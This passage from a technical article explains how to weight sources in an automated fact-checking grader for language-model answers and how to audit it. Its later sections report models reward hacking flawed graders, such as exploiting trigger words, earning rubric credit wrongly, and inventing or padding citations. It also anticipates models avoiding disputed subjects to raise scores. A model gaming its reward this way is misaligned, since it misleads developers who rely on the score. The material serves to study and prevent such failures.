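The system also searches for an opposite version of each claim, to find evidence against it. This can easily go wrong. In one of the paper's own examples, the opposite version of "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" was "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which means the same thing. The gains from the extra search were usually small. According to the paper's formula, the system also drops any sentence that both searches find, which could remove some of the most relevant evidence.

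Collections can also agree because they share a source. Google indexes Wikipedia and PubMed, and a Wikipedia article may cite the same abstract that PubMed returns. Even after duplicate sentences are removed, the grader still has to group the merged results by original source.

Searching for contrary evidence can be useful even when all the answers agree. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a model answer each medical question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and for 100 of these (13.4%) the shared answer was wrong. The researchers then searched for evidence against each answer and asked the model again. Across their tests, it abandoned wrong answers 14% to 27% of the time and right ones 3% to 6% of the time. This check can therefore help flag doubtful claims, but a claim that passes may still be false, because the model kept most of its wrong answers.

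### What a two-source rule rejects and accepts

The most obvious drawback of requiring two independent sources is that the grader rejects true claims that have only one. In the simulated news stream, the two-chain rule accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had a single source, but only 22% when four-fifths did. These figures follow almost directly from the assumptions. The actual loss would depend on the share of true claims on the real web that have only one source, which is unknown and surely varies by subject.

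The rule also favours topics that many people write about. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of finding each independent report of a fact. If two reports exist, it will find both only 25% of the time. If eight exist, it will find at least two 96% of the time. An accurate answer about a small bridge would then score far below an equally accurate one about the Golden Gate Bridge. The rule would also reject many of the local and recent facts that an allowlist rejects.

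However, the rule does not protect against sources that coordinate without copying. Two outlets can agree to publish the same false story, each with its own text, names and quotations. In the experiment with real articles, the two-chain rule accepted 99% of such claims, and removing copies made no difference to phi4 or Llama 3.2. Shared ownership, shared funding or suspiciously close publication times may reveal some of these cases. Honest sources can also make the same mistake separately, for example by misreading the same ambiguous plaque.

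### When one source should be enough

A fixed requirement for two sources doesn't account for how reliable each source is. If a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, support from one source that is right 95% of the time makes the odds 19 to 1 in its favour. Two independent sources that agree, each right 80% of the time, make the odds only 16 to 1 (4 × 4), so the single source is slightly better evidence.

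A practical rule is to accept one source if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is a primary source for this exact claim, because it made the record, observed the event or took the decision in question.
2. It has no strong reason to misstate the fact.
3. The grader has the original document or a copy it can verify.
4. A search for contrary evidence finds no independent source that disagrees.

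A court's judgment is enough to show what the court ruled, and a company's official filing is enough to show who runs it. The company's claim that its product is the safest on the market fails the second condition. A trial report is a primary source for what the trial found, but the claim that the drug works in general is broader and may need a second trial. Under the third condition, a blogger's summary of a court ruling is only as reliable as the blogger.

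For Harrow Bridge, the county's record of the opening ceremony would be enough to establish that it opened in 1934, no matter how many travel sites give 1931. A newspaper report published at the time of the 1968 closure could also be enough on its own, if the grader could find it. The engineering society's page on Edith Marsh is less clear. It would meet the first condition if the society held her signed drawings, but not if someone had written the page from a later book.

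When a claim has only one source and that is not enough to accept it, the grader should label the claim "single source" instead of rejecting it, and report how many claims have that label. It should first remove copies, so that reprints of one report don't count as independent sources. When Metales and colleagues allowed phi4 to answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the false claims with one report, but for only 4% of those with three reprints.

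## Choosing where in the pipeline the weights act

Once a grader has a credibility score for each source and has identified which reports are copies, it can use that information at four points. It can drop weak sources right after the search, rank passages from reliable sources higher, give the judging model the source of each passage, or have the model judge each passage separately and then weight its votes. The same scores can lead to different verdicts depending on where the grader applies them.

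### Four places to use a credibility score

Suppose a search for the false claim "Harrow Bridge opened in 1931" returns the three travel sites that copied the old brochure and a local newspaper that gives 1934. Each travel site is right 60% of the time and the newspaper 90% of the time.

A filter removes sources below a cut-off before any other step. With a cut-off of 0.7, only the newspaper remains and the grader rejects the false date. With a cut-off of 0.5, all four pages remain and nothing changes. An allowlist is an extreme filter, and both have the drawback that no later stage can recover a dropped page.

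Ranking is gentler. Most graders pass only a few passages to the judging model, and the ranking decides which ones. A grader can add credibility to the usual measure of relevance:

s = relevance + β × credibility

Here β sets how much credibility counts. Suppose the travel pages have a relevance of 0.95, because they match the claim's wording, and the newspaper has 0.6. With β at 0.8, each travel page scores 1.43 and the newspaper 1.32. If the judging model has room for only three passages, the newspaper is left out. Raising β to 1.2 would include the newspaper, but a page with a relevance of 0.1 and a credibility of 0.9 would then outrank one with a relevance of 0.95 and a credibility of 0.1. If there is room for all four passages, the ranking affects only their order.

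The third option is to keep every passage and attach a description of its source, such as a rating or a media background check. A description can include details that a single number cannot, for instance that an outlet is reliable on sport but state-run. However, the description's influence then depends on the judging model and may differ each time.

In the last option, the judging model reads each passage alone and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Ordinary code then adds up the weighted votes. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and the code can count a copy chain once. But the model can't combine two passages that settle a claim only when read together.

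None of these methods can make up for a search that returns the wrong kinds of pages. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official sources, while Anthropic's models took 12% from official sources and about a third from blogs. Models that shared a search service cited similar kinds of sources.

### A direct comparison on conflicting evidence

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the first three options on a dataset called CONFACT. They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and saved the top ten Google results. GPT-4 then classified each page as supporting or refuting the claim. It found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them.

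The source information came from Media Bias/Fact Check. For each question, a keyword search chose five passages, and one of three small open models answered. The table gives accuracy and macro F1 on the 611 claims, both out of 100.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source information: direct answer | 71.4 / 66.1 | 78.4 / 46.0 (probably a misprint) | 77.6 / 70.8 |
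| No source information: majority vote of passages | 79.9 / 46.0 | 79.7 / 45.9 | 79.5 / 45.8 |
| No source information: instruction to ignore misleading passages | 72.2 / 63.3 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 76.1 / 70.7 |
| No source information: reasoning before answering | 77.6 / 68.5 | 72.3 / 67.7 | 75.5 / 71.5 |
| Filtering out weak sources | 71.5 / 66.3 | 78.4 / 69.9 | 77.7 / 71.0 |
| Ranking with credibility scores | 67.8 / 62.8 | 75.6 / 65.6 | 75.1 / 67.8 |
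| Ranking with scores rounded to 0 or 1 | 68.1 / 63.6 | 74.3 / 64.6 | 74.5 / 67.7 |
| Source shown: direct answer | 73.2 / 68.0 | 79.2 / 70.5 | 79.9 / 73.1 |
| Source shown: reasoning before answering | 78.1 / 68.3 | 71.9 / 67.8 | 76.9 / 73.9 |
| Source shown: instruction to ignore misleading passages | 74.5 / 64.6 | 80.0 / 70.1 | 73.7 / 69.0 |
| Source shown: passages judged separately, then compared by the model | 76.8 / 68.4 | 67.9 / 64.4 | 66.6 / 64.5 |

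The results on the 287 human-confirmed conflicts were similar. This table gives macro F1 for the main methods.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Reasoning before answering | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| Filtering | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Ranking with credibility scores | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Source shown, direct answer | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
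| Source shown, reasoning before answering | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

Filtering had almost no effect, raising Llama's correct answers on the larger set from 436 to 437. Ge and colleagues also tried generating background checks for sources without a published rating, which gave the filter more pages to remove. Llama's macro F1 then fell to 62.3 on the larger set and 58.7 on the smaller one. Removing a misleading page can do harm if that page also explains what the dispute is about.

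Ranking by credibility lowered macro F1 by about 3 points for Llama and Mistral, and by 6 points for Qwen2 on the smaller set. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible source may have little useful information about the claim. The treatment of unrated sources may also have contributed, because ranking hurt performance less on the larger set when generated checks covered them.

Showing the source to the judging model helped most, but the gain was small. When the models answered directly, Llama gave 11 more correct answers out of 611 and Mistral gave 14 more. The benefit depended on the prompt. When the models reasoned before answering, source information raised Mistral's macro F1 by 2.4 points on the larger set but made no real difference to Llama's. When the prompt told the models to ignore misleading passages, source information lowered Mistral's score.

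### Why 80% accuracy can mean very little

Majority voting has some of the highest accuracies in the first table, all close to 80%. But 486 of the 611 claims are false, so a program that always answered "no" would score 79.5%. On the smaller set, where 236 of 287 claims are false, it would score 82.2%, compared with 82.9% for majority voting with all three models.

Macro F1 reveals this because it gives the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" equal weight. On the larger set, always answering "no" gets an F1 of 88.6 for "no" and 0 for "yes", an average of 44.3. Majority voting got about 46. Its accuracy and macro F1 imply that it recognised only 2 of the 125 true claims with each model.

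The vote came out "no" almost every time, on claims that are mostly false. Ge and colleagues attribute the weakness of voting to misleading sources outnumbering reliable ones, which can happen but doesn't explain this pattern. More likely, the models answered "no" whenever a single passage failed to confirm the claim. A grader that votes therefore needs a third option, with a weight of zero, for passages that don't address the claim.

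Ge and colleagues report that source information raised Llama's macro F1 by 10 points on the larger set, but their table shows a gain of 3.2 points over direct answering, from 66.1 to 69.3. The higher score is the best result with source information, and it used generated checks to fill in missing ratings. It is only 0.8 points above the best result without source information (68.5).

### A newer test with weighted votes

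The three models in the main comparison date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the models current graders use. Ge and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, whose macro F1 rose from 70.4 to 71.3 with source information.

*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also used a model that is now old, the larger GPT-4o, but its test includes weighted voting. The model reads each piece of evidence separately, decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant, and gives it four scores from 0 to 1. These measure how directly the evidence addresses the claim, whether the names, dates and numbers match, how reliable the source seems, and how much factual content the evidence has. The average of the four scores is the vote's weight. The side with the greater total wins, but further checks can change "supported" to "refuted" if the evidence doesn't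 establish the claim.

This system reached a macro F1 of 83.1 on the 611 claims and 77.1 on the 287. Without the step that scores and adds up the evidence, it reached 73.9 and 74.0. Source reliability seems to have contributed little to that gain. Zhang and colleagues varied the importance of the four scores, including settings that gave reliability no weight, and macro F1 changed by at most 1.3 points on any dataset. The reliability score was the model's own estimate, so a well-tested external rating might matter more. Still, much of the benefit of weighted voting may come from giving less weight to irrelevant passages.

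Zhang and colleagues also ran the source-aware method from CONFACT with GPT-4o. It scored 74.2 on the larger set, ahead of most methods without source information, but only 62.5 on the smaller one, behind several of those methods. Showing sources to the judging model therefore does not consistently help, and a developer should compare the options on the model the grader will use.

### How models weigh sources without help

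If a judging model already discounted weak sources properly, it wouldn't need added weights. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers. They asked each question, then told the model what answer a named news site gave and measured how far the model moved from its first answer. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, as measured by Lin and colleagues' composite reliability score.

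The models changed their answers only slightly more in response to reliable sites than to unreliable ones. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source first, helped.

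Broad types of source have a clearer effect. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's profession. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, so the models could not draw on memory of the facts or the sources. Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

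Repetition overturned this ranking. When two social media users supplied identical tables and a government agency supplied a conflicting one, every model favoured the social media answer. The same happened when a single user's table appeared twice, even though the repeat added no evidence. On average, the repeated table moved the probability of an answer by 30 to 34 percentage points. Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition usually did not restore the original ranking.

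Changing the layout of the evidence reduced the effect of repetition more than the instruction did. When one table listed both social media users as its sources, the models still favoured the government answer, and the average shift was only 6 points. A grader can therefore reduce the effect by printing a repeated passage once and listing its publishers beside it. Additional training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model.

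Models can also give weight to unverifiable claims about where information came from. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems along with wrong answers. The models accepted a wrong answer more often when it came as the output of a software tool than when it came from a user. Within a user's message, the unverified claim "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is", typically by 18 percentage points.

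A publisher can make a web page seem more reliable by claiming that its figures come from official records. The grader's code should therefore set the source label from the page's address and keep it separate from the page's text. If a travel site attributes the 1931 date to the county archive, the label should still name the travel site until the grader has found the archive's record.

Telling a model to evaluate its evidence doesn't guarantee that it will act on the evaluation. Kawada and Kellis also gave 12 models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. When a model had rejected a solution in a separate check, it still used that solution in its answer 93% to 100% of the time. These tasks are very different from reading web pages, and on some science problems one model adopted fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer. But the result is a good reason to apply the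 weights in code instead of relying on the judging model.

The models in the arithmetic tests largely discounted a message repeated word for word, unlike those in Schuster's tests. The format of the evidence and the choice of models probably both affect the result, so a developer shouldn't assume that either finding will hold for a new grader.

The judging model's memory acts as another source, but nobody has set its weight. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to judge claims repeatedly without evidence, then gave each model falsified evidence for claims it had judged correctly. On claims they had consistently judged correctly, DeepSeek-V3 kept the correct verdict 72% of the time and Llama 3 8B 30%. On claims they had consistently got wrong, accurate evidence corrected 41%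 of DeepSeek's verdicts and 31% of Llama's. Two graders with identical source weights can therefore reach different verdicts because their judging models rely on memory to different degrees.

### Adding up the votes with log-odds

For weighted voting, a developer needs a rule that turns reliability into a weight. Bayes' rule supplies one. If a source is right with probability r, it will support a true claim with probability r and a false one with probability 1 − r. Its support therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by r/(1 − r). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source gets the weight

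w = ln(r / (1 − r))

The grader starts with the claim's prior log-odds, which is zero if the claim is as likely to be true as false. It adds w for each independent source that supports the claim and subtracts w for each one that contradicts it. If the total is L, the probability that the claim is true is 1 / (1 + e^−L).

In the Harrow Bridge example, a travel site with r = 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, and the newspaper with r = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20. The table shows the results of applying different rules to the claim that the bridge opened in 1931.

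| Rule | Weight for the claim | Weight against | Result | Travel sites needed to outweigh the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 3 | 1 | True (wrong) | 2 |
| Linear weights, equal to r | 1.8 | 0.9 | True (wrong) | 2 |
| Log-odds, every report counted | 1.22 | 2.20 | Probability of 0.27 | 6 |
| Log-odds, copies counted once | 0.41 | 2.20 | Probability of 0.14 | No number is enough |

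Linear weights fail because they give the travel site two-thirds as much influence as the newspaper, although its report is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The log-odds rule gives it less than a fifth as much. A source that was no better than a coin toss would get a linear weight of 0.5, so enough such pages could outvote any source, but its log-odds weight would be zero. Subtracting chance accuracy first, as RA-RAG's rescaling does, gives the travel site a linear weight of 0.2 and the newspaper 0.8 on a yes-or-no question, so it would take five travel sites to outvote the newspaper.

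Log-odds weights only increase the number of copies needed for a false claim to win. Five copies leave the probability of the false date at 46%, and a sixth raises it to 56%. Counting the original and its copies as one source removes the problem, provided the grader finds all the copies.

Partial dependence can also keep the copies from outweighing the newspaper, which has the same weight as about 5.4 independent travel sites. If the sites' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the sites together count for at most 5 independent ones, however many there are, but that limit is too approximate to decide such a close case.

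Counting each copy separately can distort the result far more if the grader compares several possible dates. With the formula from *Integrating Conflicting Data* and ten equally likely wrong years, treating the three travel sites as independent would give 1931 a probability of about 97%. Counting them as one source would give it about 13%, close to the yes-or-no result, so grouping the copies matters more here than the choice between the two calculations.

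The weights also depend on r being accurate. If the newspaper is right only 75% of the time, counting every travel site separately gives the false date a probability of 53% instead of 27%, and counting the copies once gives it 33%. The developer should therefore set r from accuracy on labelled claims, as with published ratings, instead of using the score directly.

Very high estimates of r need a limit. An r of 0.99 gives a weight of 4.6, more than twice the newspaper's, and an r of 1 gives an infinite weight, so one error from that source could outweigh any amount of contrary evidence. An r below 0.5 gives a negative weight, so the source's support would count against a claim. Setting that weight to zero is usually safer unless labelled claims show that the source is consistently wrong on that subject.

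Misreading by the judging model lowers the effective reliability of every page. If the model correctly identifies whether a page supports or contradicts a claim with probability j, the vote is right with probability

rj + (1 − r)(1 − j)

For a source with r = 0.9 and a model with j = 0.9, the combined reliability is 0.82, and the weight falls from 2.20 to 1.52. The grader should use the lower weight unless the developer measured r from the model's own readings, in which case r already accounts for the model's errors.

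### When the grader should abstain

A probability close to 50% is a poor basis for a verdict. The range in which the grader should abstain depends on the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0.2 for abstaining, the grader should accept a claim only if its probability is above 80%, reject it only if the probability is below 20%, and otherwise abstain. In the example, the grader would abstain if it counted every travel site, which gives 27%, but reject the claim if it counted the copies once, which gives 14%.

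The grader may abstain for different reasons. The probability stays at 50% if the search finds nothing, but it is also 50% if two sources with a reliability of 0.9 contradict each other. The grader should label the first claim "not covered", as it would with an allowlist, and the second "disputed". It can tell them apart by adding up the weight of the evidence on both sides, which is zero in the first case and 4.4 in the second.

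The grader should also abstain if a plausible change in the reliability estimates would alter the verdict. With the copies counted once, lowering the newspaper's r from 0.9 to 0.75 raises the probability of the false date from 14% to 33%, so a confident rejection becomes an abstention. A developer can automate this check by calculating each probability with low, middle and high reliability estimates.

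Some sources only appear to conflict. One page may report that work on Harrow Bridge began in 1931 and another that the bridge opened in 1934, and both are right. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) includes a prompt that has the model classify the disagreement before answering. Its categories include complementary information, where documents cover different times, places or definitions, and conflicting opinions or research results. The grader should classify the disagreement before it counts votes, because a page about the start of construction shouldn't count as a vote on the opening date.

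Offering the judging model an option to abstain is not enough, because many models barely consider it. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "Can't be answered" as a third choice, and the models had too little information to settle any of the conflicts. Without source labels, seven of the 13 models still gave that choice a probability below 3%, and only one gave it more than half. The grader's code should therefore decide whether to abstain, based on the calculated probability. People seem more willing to admit doubt. In a small trial by Ge and colleagues, four language researchers judging 20 CONFACT claims often answered "unsure", and their accuracy stayed close to 50% with or without background information.

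A fixed tie-breaking rule hides these cases. The system by Zhang and colleagues treats a tie as "refuted". Treating ties as "supported" instead raised its performance by 4.2 points on the 287 CONFACT claims and lowered it by 2.2 points on another dataset. On CONFACT, changing the tie rule affected performance more than any change in the importance of the four quality scores.

### Reporting the score with its evidence

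For each claim, the grader should keep the passages it relied on, the sources grouped by copy chain, and the reliability rating assigned to each, with its date. A probability of 14% alone doesn't show which ratings the grader used, or whether it found one reliable page against the claim or a dozen weak ones. The record for the 1931 claim would list one chain of three travel sites at 0.6 in favour and one newspaper at 0.9 against. A reader who distrusted the newspaper could recalculate the result with a lower weight, and one who knew that the newspaper took its date from a reliable local history could find that book.

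Such a record also helps auditors find mistakes in the ratings. In one error that Ge and colleagues examined, the question was whether Britain's deficit had fallen under the Conservatives. The correct answer, supported by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, was yes. The model answered no because a generated background check had wrongly described a conflicting source, Tax Research UK, as highly reliable. An auditor who saw only the verdict might have blamed the search or the judging model instead of the background check.

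For a whole answer, the grader should report the number of disputed claims along with the overall score and the counts of supported, contradicted and uncovered claims.

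## Checking a weighted grader for bias before using its score as a reward

Source weights can make a grader more accurate overall and still make it worse at judging some kinds of claim. Each weighting method has weak spots, such as small outlets that nobody has rated or recent facts that no approved source has covered. A developer should check for these problems before relying on the score, especially if it will serve as a reward in training.

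### Comparing errors group by group

The test needs claims with known answers. The developer sorts them by topic, language, country, political lean, age of the claim and size of the outlet that first reported it. The grader then judges every claim with and without weights, using the same retrieved pages and the same judging model. For each group, the developer compares two rates:

false support rate = false claims marked as supported / all false claims

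false rejection rate = true claims marked as unsupported or false / all true claims

The sorting has to come before the grading and depend on the claim, not on the pages the grader finds. Otherwise, a local story would count as national news if the search returned only national newspapers. Political lean is the hardest to assign. One workable rule is to record which side's outlets reported the claim, since a biased grader is most likely to reject true claims that only one side reports. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) warns that biased fact-checking can exclude marginalised voices. He cites research showing that journalists rated men's claims as more credible than women's, so the sex of the person quoted may be worth adding to the groups.

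Suppose a developer tests 1,000 claims, 800 from national news and 200 from local news (the figures are invented).

| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| National news, false support | 90 of 300 (30%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| National news, false rejection | 45 of 500 (9%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| Local news, false support | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Local news, false rejection | 15 of 150 (10%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
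| All claims, false support | 100 of 350 (29%) | 50 of 350 (14%) |
| All claims, false rejection | 60 of 650 (9%) | 60 of 650 (9%) |
| All claims, accuracy | 84% | 89% |

Overall, accuracy rises by 5 points, false support halves and false rejection stays the same. But the grader now rejects twice as many true local claims as before, which doesn't show in the total because it rejects 15 fewer true national ones. Accuracy on local news falls from 87.5% to 82.5%.

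Small groups can produce such a result by chance. If the weights corrected 3 wrong verdicts on true local claims but made 18 correct ones wrong, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the harm is almost certainly real. In a group with only 20 true claims, a rise from 2 false rejections to 4 would also be a doubling, but the p-value would be 0.5. Comparing dozens of groups will also produce a few differences by chance, so the developer should retest any suspicious group on new claims.

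It helps to decide before the test how large an increase in any group is acceptable. If the weights fail the test, the developer can raise the default weight for small outlets, or label claims "single source" or "not covered" instead of rejecting them. The developer should report how often each group gets those labels, because a grader that stops rejecting local claims but declines to judge most of them still treats local news differently.

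### Swapping the name of the source

A swap test isolates the effect of the source's name by giving the judging model the same passage twice, attributed to a different source each time. A difference between groups doesn't show that the name caused it, since local news pages may also be shorter or vaguer.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 language models choose news articles. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names while keeping the articles the same noticeably changed the choices. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist names, even when the article came from a right-leaning outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. Choosing an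 article is partly a matter of taste, so the effect could be smaller when a model judges whether a passage supports a claim.

The source's name has to change everywhere it appears, because articles often mention their own publisher. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) describes a design for items such as search results that replaces every mention of the site in the title and snippet with "the website" and shows the assigned source only in the address field. Each pair of items appears four times, in both orders with the true sources and in both orders with the swapped ones, so any preference for the first item cancels out.

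Replacing the outlet's name with an invented one is a better control than removing it, because Schuster and colleagues found that all their models preferred information with a named source to information without one.

A source-weighted grader should change its score after some source swaps, so the developer has to work out the correct change in advance. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false and has one supporting page. With log-odds weights, a source with a reliability of 0.9 gives the claim a probability of 90%, and one with 0.6 gives it 60%. Replacing the first source with the second should therefore lower the probability by 30 points, while swapping two sources with a reliability of 0.9 should change nothing. If the probability drops from 90% to 78% when a right-leaning outlet replaces an equally reliable left-leaning one, the judging model is favoring the left-leaning outlet.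 If the swap from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the probability to 50%, the model and the code are probably both discounting the weaker source. When the code applies the weights, hiding the source's name from the judging model solves both problems.

Two more variations are useful. The first changes a source's rating but keeps its name, which shows whether the judging model uses the rating at all. An experiment in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) did this by varying only a source's stated record of accuracy. The second changes how the prompt identifies the same publisher. In Khan's tests, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given the service's name, but only 53% when given its X handle. Impostors could exploit such gaps by using names that look familiar.

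### What changes when a model trains on the score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A mistake that affected 1% of answers before training can affect most of them afterwards if it earns a higher score.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by deliberately adding errors to a grader for arithmetic problems, where the right answer could always be calculated. Random errors only slowed learning. Accepting any answer that contained a certain word did far more damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that a model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model added "Certainly" to mostly sound reasoning,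 but for "python" it learned to write something resembling computer code and then give an arbitrary number.

The grader's error rate before training did not predict the outcome. In another test, the grader accepted answers close to the right number. Accepting near misses only above or only below that number produced fewer errors at first than accepting both, but did more harm. A developer therefore can't approve a grader as a reward just because its false support rate is low.

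False rejections can also change what a model does. When the grader rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to earn the reward by answering in Chinese. That was harmless, but a model that keeps losing credit for true claims about local news could just as easily learn to stop making them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a task much closer to fact-checking. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using another language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Before training, the weaker grader, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. During training, the researchers measured how often all three panel models rejected credit that the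 model had just begun to earn on a criterion.

| Questions | Grader used in training | Wrong credit early in training | Wrong credit late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o mini | 39% | 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | 63% | 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450. The grader wrongly gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for points the answer had not stated, and for covering only the right general topic.

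A better grader greatly reduced the problem but did not make the answers better overall. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, apparently because most criteria rewarded including something. Similarly, a factuality score that counts supported claims doesn't measure whether those claims answer the question.

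### Three habits a source-weighted reward could teach

None of these experiments used source weights. The table therefore separates related behaviour that researchers have observed from behaviour that is only expected.

| What the model may learn | Status | What to log | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To cite highly rated domains whatever their pages say | Expected; unsupported and invented citations observed | The rating of each cited domain, and whether the cited passage supports the claim | Replace cited passages with irrelevant ones from the same domains; the score should fall sharply |
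| To make only claims that approved sources cover | Expected; avoidance of answers a grader rejects observed in arithmetic | Claims per answer by topic, and the share not covered | Ask questions whose key facts appear only outside the approved list, and count how many the model gives |
| To avoid disputed subjects | Expected | Refusals and answers without checkable claims, by topic | Ask about disputed subjects, using a list of facts that a full answer needs, and compare with the model before training |

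The citation problem arises only if the grader uses the pages that the model cites instead of running its own searches. Onweller and colleagues found that working links to relevant pages often fail to support the claims, and that more searching made this worse. As the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, its share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while at least 92% of its links still worked and led to relevant pages. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. A reward that checked only whether a link worked and its domain had a good rating would miss nearly all of this decline.

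These results don't show that rewards cause bad citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones by 47.8 points more after this training than before it. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. This fits the idea that training rewards answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi did not vary the reward, and the trained models may just have been better at following the instruction to cite something.

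Some training methods try to close this loophole. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes irrelevant citations, so that an agent can't gain by citing every page it retrieved. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) adds a reward based on how the agent responds when the training program alters the evidence. In *STAMP* (2026), Xu, Xu and colleagues give credit for a cited page only if it supports a specific fact needed for the answer, not just the general topic. Their method raised accuracy on three search benchmarks by 2 to 5.5 points, but it needs a map of the relevant facts for every training question. They did not test whether it reduced misleading citations.

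A model might avoid disputed subjects because leaving out disputed claims can raise its score. Suppose an answer contains ten true claims, and the grader accepts the eight uncontroversial ones 95% of the time and the two disputed ones 50% of the time. The expected precision is 0.86, but it rises to 0.95 if the model drops the disputed claims. A recall term such as the one in F1@K helps only a little, because the model can replace the disputed claims with two easy facts. Rewarding abstention can have the same effect. If declining to answer earns 0.6, a model gains by declining whenever the grader would accept its answer less than 60% of the time, even if the answer is always right.

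Logs can reveal signs of a problem, but they can't confirm that the grader is accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a complete record of questions, answers and rewards looks the same whether the accepted answers are all correct or some are wrong. The record contains only the grader's verdicts, so collecting more of it doesn't reveal the grader's mistakes. Someone has to check a sample of accepted answers without relying on the grader.

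### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the grader errs, it may seem possible to subtract the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give this correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

The observed reward is 1 if the grader accepts a claim and 0 if it doesn't. The false support rate is ρ₀ and the false rejection rate is ρ₁. For the weighted grader in the news example, these are about 0.14 and 0.09, so the denominator, 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, is 0.77. The corrected reward is (1 − 0.14) / 0.77, or 1.12, for an accepted claim and −0.14 / 0.77, or −0.18, for a rejected one.

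These rewards are correct on average. The grader accepts 91% of true claims, so a true claim earns an average of 0.91 × 1.12 − 0.09 × 0.18, or about 1. It accepts 14% of false claims, so a false claim earns an average of 0.14 × 1.12 − 0.86 × 0.18, or about 0. The formula also corrects the overall acceptance rate. If 80% of a model's claims are true, the grader will accept about 75.6% of all its claims, and (0.756 − 0.14) / 0.77 recovers the 80%.

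But the correction assumes that every true claim has the same chance of rejection and every false claim the same chance of acceptance. In the news example, the chances differ:

| Claims | Share the grader accepts | Average corrected reward | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, national | 94% | 1.04 | 1 |
| True, local | 80% | 0.86 | 1 |
| False, national | 15% | 0.01 | 0 |
| False, local | 10% | −0.05 | 0 |

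Before the correction, true national claims scored 0.14 higher on average than true local ones. The gap is now 0.18, so the correction has increased the model's incentive to avoid local news.

Errors tied to a particular source are worse. Suppose the grader accepts every false claim that trusted sites have copied from one another and rejects all other false claims. Its overall false support rate can still be 14%, but each copied false claim scores 1.12, more than the average true claim. Training will make such claims more common, which raises the false support rate and makes the correction out of date.

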